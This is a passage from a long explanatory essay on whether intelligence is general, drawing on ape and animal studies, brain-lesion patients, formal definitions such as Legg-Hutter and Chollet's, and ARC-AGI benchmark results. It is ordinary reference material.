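The overall scores fit the cultural hypothesis almost perfectly, but the results on individual tasks fit it less well. Getting food with a stick was a single trial, yet it counted as much towards the physical score as a 15-trial task about judging which tools would work. Without the stick task, the children's physical score rises to about 73% and the chimpanzees' falls to 67%. The copying task had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Leaving it out cuts the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks from 38 points to 20, which is still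 large.

The children also did better than the chimpanzees on all three of the other tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, whether food rattling in a cup or a wish in somebody's head. That ability would be broader than social skill but still much narrower than general intelligence.

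The apes may also have been at a disadvantage. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) point out in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that humans tested all the subjects, so only the apes had to deal with another species, which should matter most on the social tasks. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann's team replied that the parents and instructions would have affected the physical tasks too, that the one study comparing human and ape demonstrators had found no difference, and that the children were shyer than the apes during testing.

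In their reply, the team also conceded that in the copying task, children prefer to follow the exact method they have seen, while apes often prefer to solve the problem in their own way. So the biggest gap in the study, 86% against 10%, is at least partly a difference in preference rather than ability.

Later studies raise doubts about the tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for birds. If the tasks barely separate baboons from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers isn't very informative. The social result is harder to dismiss, because the social tasks did separate children from apes. Herrmann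 and colleagues also cite work on dogs, which do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones.

A more basic reason the tie doesn't refute Yudkowsky is that the tasks measured skill, while his argument is about learning ability. A child of two and a half has learned very little of what she will eventually know, whereas a ten-year-old chimpanzee is well on the way to adulthood. A large difference in learning ability could produce a small difference in skill at that age and an enormous one twenty years later.

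Culture and general intelligence are less opposed than the debate suggests. Someone had to work out how to make a poisonous plant edible before anyone could copy the method. Learning from others is also a very general ability, since a child can use it to pick up weaving, arithmetic or the rules of cricket.

Evolution may have improved social and individual learning together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, using animals kept in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as we would expect if selection for social learning also improves individual learning. But this is another comparison of two species, and the Sumatrans were also more cautious and better at holding back impulses, either of which may have helped.

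Scientists disagree about how much culture contributed to the evolution of large brains. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* argues that the benefit of exchanging information is too small to explain why animals live in groups and grow big brains, given the disadvantages of both. It cites a study in which baboons' skill at finding food at age one, before most of their social life, predicted their lifetime reproductive success. It is also unclear whether only humans have cumulative culture, in which behaviour improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent. *What we know and don't know about great ape cultural communication* describes recent evidence that other primates have rudimentary forms of it.

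If culture explains most of the human advantage, a species can gain many new abilities without a comparable improvement in its brains. The fact that humans have built Mars probes is then weaker evidence for a single powerful capacity in each person. This offers little reassurance about AI, however, because language models learn from an enormous written record of human culture.

### General factors in mice, birds and monkeys

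Researchers have also looked for general factors in animals by testing many members of one species. Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave mice five tasks that involved different kinds of learning. As *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* explains, each mouse gets a score for how quickly it learns each task, and the first principal component of these scores gives its overall score.

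*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that in several experiments on mice, performance correlated positively across all the tasks, and the first component captured 38% to 43% of the variation. It would capture 20% if five tasks were unrelated. Five equally correlated tasks would need correlations of about 0.23 to 0.29 to produce the mouse figures, compared with an average of 0.41 in the human study with 62 tasks.

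Schooling and family wealth can't explain the correlations in mice, so something else must. It could be a general ability to learn, but it could also be something like illness or fearfulness, which might make a mouse slow at everything.

Results from birds are more mixed. Most species tested so far have one general factor, as mice and humans do, but song sparrows had two. In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, wild Australian magpies took three physical tests and one social test. The physical tests all contributed strongly to a component that captured 41% of the variation, but the social test did not. This looks a little like the division between physical and social skills that Herrmann and colleagues proposed, although one social test is weak evidence.

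Many of these studies are too small to be convincing. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* notes that they typically involve fewer than 20 animals, and describes three in which 6, 8 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. With 20 animals and six unrelated tests, the first component will capture about a third of the variation on average by chance, though the tests wouldn't usually all correlate positively. A figure like the 34% reported for New Zealand robins therefore means little unless the sample is large.

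Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared whole species using published reports of primates inventing new behaviour, using tools, extracting hidden food and learning from each other. They corrected the counts for how much scientists had studied each species, since less-studied species would have fewer reports. They found that species with high rates of one behaviour tended to have high rates of the others, and proposed a general intelligence that varies between species.

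A general factor across species doesn't imply one within any species. Suppose three species of monkey have average scores of 20, 50 and 80 on a memory test, and the same averages on a test of tool use. The correlation between the species' averages is 1, so the averages fit a perfect general factor. But within each species, monkeys with better memories may be no better or worse with tools than the rest, so that the correlation between individuals is 0 and there is no general factor.

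A species could easily be good at several things because each ability evolved separately for the same reason. In a forest where food is scattered and hard to open, animals benefit from both good memory and skilled hands, even if the two have nothing in common in the brain. Related species also inherit traits from the same ancestor, so ten species may provide much less evidence than ten independent cases. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three groups of primates (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) account for 96% of recorded tool use, so a few lineages have a large influence on comparisons across species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, concludes that researchers must study variation within a species before they can attribute differences between species to anything like human g.

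Language models have the same problem. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so abilities may rise together from model to model because engineers worked on all of those abilities.

Yudkowsky's comparison is also between species. Humans are better than chimpanzees at both language and toolmaking, but this is weak evidence of a common capacity, because natural selection could have favoured each separately. Our ability to prove theorems is better evidence, because our ancestors didn't need it to survive. It must be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and at least some of those must be quite general, though there could be one general ability or many.

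Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the animal evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They cautioned that researchers still needed to check whether the statistical factor reflects general intelligence, and proposed tests. They also favoured a cultural explanation of how such intelligence evolved, in which young animals build their skills with a great deal of social input.

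Several critics thought even this went too far. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and so can't explain how any mental process works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and worry about ranking species by cognitive ability. In *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, Hauser (2017) rejects the choice between a mind made of specialised parts and a general one, and denies that specialised parts must be inflexible.

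The critics are right about the statistics, for the same reason that Thomson was right about human test scores. But researchers can do experiments on animals that would be unethical in people. They can alter one process in a mouse's brain and see whether the mouse's performance changes on every task or only on some.

### A brain network for hard problems

Strokes, tumours and head injuries perform cruder versions of this experiment on people.

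If a general ability depends on any one part of the brain, the best candidate is the multiple-demand network, which the neuroscientist John Duncan named. It is a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and the upper back of the brain. These regions become more active on brain scans when people do almost anything difficult, including holding items in memory, switching attention and resisting an impulse. Duncan thinks the network breaks complicated activities into steps and keeps the brain focused on what matters for the current step.

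Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) examined 80 people with damage to limited parts of the brain (*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*). Damage to each of the network's regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere did not.

Few people take an intelligence test shortly before a stroke, so the researchers had to estimate what each patient would have scored without it. They used a reading test that depends on knowledge of words, which usually survives this kind of injury. They worked out how reading scores and age predict fluid intelligence in healthy volunteers, then compared each patient's predicted score with their actual score. The method relies on people keeping old knowledge while losing the ability to solve new problems.

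Some of the network's regions lie right next to regions that process language, so a stroke often damages both. This matters because some philosophers and psychologists believe that complex thought depends on language. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied the same 80 patients again to separate the effects of damage to each system. They scanned 63 healthy people doing a memory task and 220 reading sentences, and mapped how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each system. They then measured how much of each patient's damage fell within each system and correlated it with fluid intelligence and with verbal fluency, which is the number of words a person can produce in a minute that begin with a given letter. Before calculating the correlations with verbal fluency, they removed the part of it that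 fluid intelligence predicts.

| | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the multiple-demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Damage to the language system | 0.04 | −0.28 |

A negative figure means more damage went with worse performance. Neither positive figure was statistically significant. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and value it because it rules out the possibility that one kind of damage was just more severe, or one test just harder. In either case, the same patients should do worse on both tests.

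The correlations are small; at −0.30, damage to the network accounts for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence people lost. The researchers also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage), in whom a contribution from language would be easiest to see. But Evelina Fedorenko, who led the study with Woolgar, cites other research in which people with severe aphasia could still think in many complex ways. Her scans of healthy people also show little activity in language regions while they solve problems that don't involve words.

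So reasoning and language can be separated in adults. This is evidence against one ability doing everything, but many tasks could still share an ability. Before the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, verbal fluency correlated at 0.41 with one of the fluid intelligence tests.

A brain network that helps with every hard task could contain several abilities rather than one. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) studied 241 patients and linked g to damage in a limited frontal and parietal network, including the white matter that connects distant regions. It suggests that general intelligence depends on connections between regions that handle words, space, memory and control. Damage to those connections could impair many abilities at once, even if the abilities themselves are separate. Kovacs and Conway's theory, which proposes several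 executive processes that many tests need, fits these results about as well as a single general ability does.

### Patients who knew what to do

Some patients with brain injuries kept their high IQ scores but could no longer run their lives. They are the most interesting patients for anyone who hopes to separate intelligence from goal pursuit. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case, a man they called EVR, in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985). EVR was a successful accountant until he was 35, when surgeons removed a tumour pressing on his frontal lobes. Afterwards his IQ was still well above average, and he could talk sensibly about business, politics and moral dilemmas.

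But he lost one job after another because he was late and disorganised. He put his savings into a business that went bankrupt, and within a few years he had divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus, seating and atmosphere, and sometimes driving past to see how busy each one was. He knew a great deal about how to live and could explain it to other people, but he rarely managed to act on it.

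Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tested for this kind of failure in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). They studied three people with frontal lobe injuries who scored well on tests of language, perception and intelligence. In one test, the patients had to run simple errands on a shopping street while following a few rules. In another, they had 15 minutes to make some progress on each of six easy tasks, which was too little time to finish any of them. The patients understood and could remember the instructions, but they tended to spend too long on one task and neglect the others. They seem to have had difficulty because nobody was there to tell them when to move on.

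*Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) challenges the idea that these cases show someone can be highly intelligent yet hopeless at pursuing goals. The Wechsler scale, the IQ test that clinicians use most, includes vocabulary and general knowledge, which people acquire over decades and may keep after an injury. When Duncan and colleagues gave tests of novel problem solving to frontal patients with superior Wechsler IQs, they found impairments of 20 to 60 points. A 20-point drop would move an average person to roughly the bottom tenth of the population. These tests measure fluid intelligence, which is more closely related to g than other abilities are, so on this view the patients had lost much of their general intelligence and their IQ scores did not reflect the loss.

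Duncan also offers an explanation for why problem solving and everyday organisation should fail together. *Binet's Error* describes a task he designed, in which people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past. They must report the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a certain cue appears. Some people can recite the rule about the cue but still don't switch when they see it, which Duncan calls goal neglect. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes it as characteristic of major frontal damage. A difficult puzzle also has rules and intermediate goals, and someone who loses track of them will fail even if they know everything needed to solve it.

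Some researchers doubt that a loss of fluid intelligence accounts for the whole problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* reports that Tranel and colleagues found no link between frontal damage and scores on a Wechsler pattern-completion test, which is supposed to measure fluid intelligence. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal damage scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on a fluid intelligence test and 1.30 below them on verbal fluency. The difference in fluency remained after adjusting for fluid intelligence.

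Duncan's own group later found that lower fluid intelligence fully explains only some of the difficulties. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues showed that it entirely explains why frontal patients do badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which people have to notice that a sorting rule has changed. It did not fully explain their performance on certain other tests, including one that involved dividing time between several jobs in a hotel and closely resembles the tests Shallice and Burgess invented. So Duncan seems to be right that many of these patients were less intelligent than their IQs implied, but this probably isn't the only reason they couldn't organise themselves.

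### From patients to machines

EVR kept most of his knowledge after his operation but lost much of his ability to use it, so a person can keep expertise without being able to pursue goals effectively. He had acquired that expertise before the operation, though, by choosing to study accountancy and sticking with it for years, so his case doesn't show that anyone can gain expertise without being able to pursue goals effectively.

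The ability to solve novel problems is much harder to separate from goal pursuit than knowledge is. Injuries that disrupt planning often damage fluid intelligence too, and an AI would need something like fluid intelligence to make scientific discoveries. The hotel test gives some hope that the overlap is incomplete, because it found people who were worse at organising themselves than at solving puzzles. But those people are very different from someone who solves research problems brilliantly and has no inclination to plan.

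Knowledge and goal pursuit may be easier to separate in machines than in patients. A language model can learn accountancy from text that people chose and prepared for it, so it doesn't need a student's persistence. It could perhaps have an expert's knowledge and very little goal pursuit from the beginning.

Other differences make separation harder to achieve or maintain in a model. A stroke can destroy planning but spare vocabulary because they depend on different parts of the brain, and a trained network may not keep them apart in the same way. An adult brain also recovers only partly from the loss of a region, while developers can restore a model's missing ability with further training. Finally, a user or a simple program can make up for some of what a model lacks by giving it one job at a time and telling it when to stop. With that kind of help, EVR might have remained a useful accountant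 despite his frontal damage.

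## Can learning ability be measured apart from skill?

Like the tests that compared toddlers with chimpanzees, tests of AI mostly measure skill rather than learning ability. A high score may mean that a model learns quickly or that its developers prepared it thoroughly.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers who know a task in advance can make a system as skilled at it as they like, either by building in the knowledge it requires or by supplying so much training data that hardly any case is new. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was as narrow as AlphaGo. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play formidably, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

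Most IQ tests are static, meaning they measure what a person can do on the day of the test. Psychologists can measure learning ability more closely with a dynamic test, in which the tester gives feedback after each problem and watches how the person improves. Dynamic tests take a lot of the tester's time and leave room for bias, but a computer can do the tester's job when the learner is a machine.

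### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both computer scientists, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They began with an informal one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
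- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a maze or a stock market.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.
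- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial can fit those four numbers and give 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that are weighted most heavily.

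Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it collects reward in only one fairly complex environment. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

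A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, more precisely, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, while Agent B's is 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the market. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is 2 bits and the shortest for the market is 4 bits. On another machine, these lengths are reversed.

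| | Weight of maze | Weight of market | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.238 | 0.125 |
| Second machine | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.106 | 0.219 |

Although neither agent has changed, A is nearly twice as intelligent as B on the first machine and about half as intelligent on the second.

Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines. Mathematicians usually ignore this change, because ten extra bits hardly matter when describing a file of a billion bits. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

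Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much a universal intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the score uses the same reference machine as the agent. Consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is also a reference machine on which it ranks almost at the top.

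Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would let us reject these as absurd. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't help, since somebody still has to choose the standard.

The measure also fails to separate learning from preparation. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by memorising AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period. It would have learned nothing for itself, but the measure depends only on the reward an agent collects.

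### The no-free-lunch theorem

Treating all problems equally, to avoid the trouble of giving environments different weights, would leave no differences in learning ability to measure. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of predicting, on each of three mornings, whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. Whatever method you use, you will get all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories and none right in one. Averaged over the eight histories, your error rate is one half, the same as if you had tossed a coin.

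David Wolpert's more general theorem applies to any finite set of inputs that each have one of two labels, and to any training set that leaves some inputs out. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally probable, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half on the inputs it has not seen. This is because half of the labellings that agree with the training data give any particular unseen input one label and half give it the other, so the data don't help predict its label.

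Some people conclude that no general learner can exist and that each problem needs its own specialised method. Critics usually reply that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since under that distribution the past is irrelevant to the future.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that real problems have a lot in common. Almost all possible data sets look like random noise, so fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits. Real data sets can usually be shortened a great deal. The researchers turned tables of data into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables covered subjects such as flight delays and clicks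 on advertisements. The networks found patterns that held for new cases, although the "images" had no meaningful spatial structure. Language models were also more likely to generate simple sequences of numbers than complicated ones, even before training.

Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that this reply doesn't settle the matter. He says he never recommended the uniform distribution, but that knowing only that real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well when its assumptions match the problems it is used on. Even testing several algorithms on spare data and keeping the best one is no better, averaged over all possible problems, than keeping the worst.

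Both sides can be right. One learner could handle engineering, medicine and law if those fields share enough structure, and Goldblum's experiments suggest that very different fields share some. But every learner needs built-in assumptions, and nobody can measure learning ability without choosing which problems count.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet accepts this and chooses the problems that humans can learn to solve. Like LeCun, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

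He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks, taking account of three quantities:

- Priors are what the system already has at the start. The formula measures them as the fraction of the shortest adequate solution that the system's initial state supplies.
- Experience is the fraction of the solution that the system gets from its training data. Seeing the same example again adds nothing.
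- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training data. It is the fraction of the solution still missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples. It is close to 0 when the test is just like the training.

For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula also includes the level of skill, the value of each task and the different courses of training a system might receive.

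Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well is 1,000 bits long, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One learner starts with 100 of those bits and gets another 200 from practice, so its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. Another learner starts with 300 bits and needs 600 from practice, so its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.67. Both end up playing equally well, but the first learner is three times as efficient.

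This describes learning ability much better than universal intelligence does, because an agent with a memorised list of actions would have enormous priors and so get little credit. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. That doubt may be justified, but it doesn't matter when we only want to measure learning ability.

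The formula is no easier to use than the last one, since all its quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity. It also requires a boundary between knowledge and the ability to learn. Chollet says tests should control for knowledge about the world, but not for assumptions about how to learn, because those assumptions are part of intelligence. He admits the distinction is partly subjective. For example, the brain's navigation system could count as knowledge of space or as a method for learning routes.

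### How the ARC tests apply it

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet designed puzzles meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which is a set of ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that infants probably have.

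ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original ones. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

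In ARC-AGI-3, a system's score for each completed level is the ratio of the human number of moves to its own, squared. A system that uses twice as many moves as a person earns 25%, and one that uses ten times as many earns 1%. Credit for beating people is capped, and later levels count for more. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers hoped that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI systems learn.

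According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level comes from someone who completed it. So although humans can solve every game, a typical person may well fail some of them.

These are some of the best-known results:

| Test | Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
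| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20% | Competition winner, searching through possible programs |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | 53.5% | Competition entries that trained further on each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | about 3% | Leading commercial models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24% | Competition winner, trained on artificial puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95% | OpenAI's own figure |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
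| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, with different software around the model |

The last two rows come from the foundation's posts *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Competition entries and commercial models work under different limits, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall rise is very large.

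### Learning, practice or better tools?

The foundation itself suspects that some of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 came from practice. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After enough of these puzzles, very little in the real test would be new to the model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta. The test uses that same colour code, but the prompt had not mentioned the code or the test's name.

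This shows that the model was familiar with ARC puzzles, but not how much the familiarity helped. The model may have recognised the format and still had to work out every answer.

Scores also fell to almost nothing each time the foundation introduced a new version. This could be because models had learned to solve one kind of puzzle rather than to learn in general. But the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, so a new version would start with low scores even if models had become much better learners.

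ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against practice. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the hidden ones are harder and mostly work differently. The designers also checked that no two games were so alike that one short program could solve both. But outside researchers can't easily check the official results. *Schema* (2026), for instance, tested its agent on the 183 levels of the public games because the organisers don't release the hidden games for general academic use. The foundation says public games are not a valid measure of progress.

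Keeping the test games secret can't stop a company from training a model on many invented games of the same general type. The foundation tries to discount systems trained this way, but companies don't give it complete records of their training data. Nothing published so far shows how much of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% came from such training.

Practice may also have improved the models' ability to learn. Someone who has played 500 unfamiliar board games will pick up the next one faster, and that is a real gain in learning ability, at least for board games. The gain would be broader if the same person also became faster at learning to cook. To find out whether the models' gains are broad, researchers would need to test the models on new subjects that don't resemble games.

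The two September figures are for the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies fairly. It scored 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the model can work from.

The higher score is legitimate, since keeping useful notes helps in any long task and people are allowed to remember what happened on the previous level. But the gap between the scores shows that "learning ability" may belong to a model and its software together rather than to the model alone.

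A harness can also contain the solution. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In that case, the researchers had probably done much of the learning themselves.

The foundation also concludes from this result that poor perception did not hold the models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". A result from one game cannot settle this, since perception could still be the obstacle in others.

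The scoring makes it hard to tell how well GPT-6 Astra learned with the standard harness. Its score of 62.7% could mean that it finished every level using about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or that it almost matched people on the first four levels of each five-level game and never finished the fifth. The launch scores are easier to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of each game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%, so a model that scored 0.5% was learning almost nothing useful.

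Counting moves also leaves out a great deal of effort. A model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty, and its training before the test doesn't count either. In terms of Chollet's formula, the test measures only experience within the game. It tries to hold priors constant by using only core knowledge, but models have already been trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet wrote in his original paper that a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes shouldn't take it.

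### Measuring more abilities

Testing many abilities also reduces the influence of any one kind of preparation. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten equally weighted areas of ability, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, and is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%.

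The scores for each area are more informative than the total. Both models did well in areas that depend on knowledge but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is close to what people usually mean by learning. The total can hide this, because a model could gain 10 points by improving its hearing and vision and still be unable to remember anything from yesterday. Most of the other areas measure current skill, so developers can raise those scores with more training data.

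Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They found that models with higher ARC scores were not reliably better at practical tasks or more popular on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. They define a model's generality as its average performance over the whole range of tasks that matter, without claiming that a hidden capacity explains that performance.

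That is a sensible way to choose a product, but it measures broad skill rather than learning ability. A model that had memorised the answer to every task in the range would get a perfect score. The score also depends on the choice of tasks and how often each occurs, so changing the mix can reverse a ranking, just as changing the reference machine did for agents A and B.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average hides important differences, and add a second measure based on how success falls as tasks get harder. It treats a model as more general when its successes are less spread out along the scale of difficulty. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, while another solves everything up to difficulty 4, their formula oddly rates the weaker model as eight times as general. The measure makes sense only alongside a measure of how much a model can do.

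### Tests of learning during use

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of whether a model can learn while it is working. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) instead gave models tests that neurologists use with patients. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, which Duncan's group used to study frontal damage. The model has to discover from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row. A model that needs fewer guesses to settle on each rule scores higher.

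The models did better on this test than on the others, and several reached the human range, though that range came from only 11 people. But the test requires very little learning, since there are only three or four possible rules. When weaker models had to work from pictures, they often found the correct rule and then stopped using it.

In another test, models had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when it also had a text description that added no information about the state of the game. So a model can look like a poor learner because of how the task is presented, which is a reason for caution about low scores on any visual test, including the early ones on ARC-AGI-3.

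A language model doesn't retain anything between turns unless software gives it the earlier text again, so Haznitrama and colleagues supplied the full history of each test. They argue, correctly, that this still tests whether a model can work out a changing rule, but it can't test whether the model would remember the rule next week. A person who learns a card game on Monday can usually play it on Friday without rereading a transcript of Monday's game.

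### How close is any of this to learning ability?

No current measure isolates learning ability. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, because it gives a system unfamiliar games and measures how much experience the system needs to master them. Scores have risen steeply, which is good evidence that the best AI systems have become much better at working out unfamiliar games. The rise is weaker evidence that they learn everything faster, since nobody outside the companies that make them knows what practice they had.

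A cleaner experiment would train several systems from scratch on the same published data, then teach them a subject that the data left out. Researchers would then know exactly what preparation each system had received. They could plot each system's skill after every lesson, test it again after a delay, and repeat the experiment with other subjects to see whether the same systems always learned fastest. Training models as large as the leading commercial ones for this purpose would be extremely expensive.

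Until somebody measures learning ability apart from skill, low scores have to be interpreted with care. A model that fails a virology exam may be incapable of learning virology, or may never have read about it. In the second case, a user with a few textbooks might be able to teach it enough to pass in an afternoon.

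## Do the abilities of language models rise together?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Even if benchmarks mostly measure skill, they can show whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Researchers treat each model as a pupil and each benchmark as an exam, then look for a general factor much as Spearman did with his schoolboys. They usually find one, and it often accounts for more of the variation in scores than g does in people. But language models are a very unusual group to test, so the same statistics may mean something different.

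### From three factors to one

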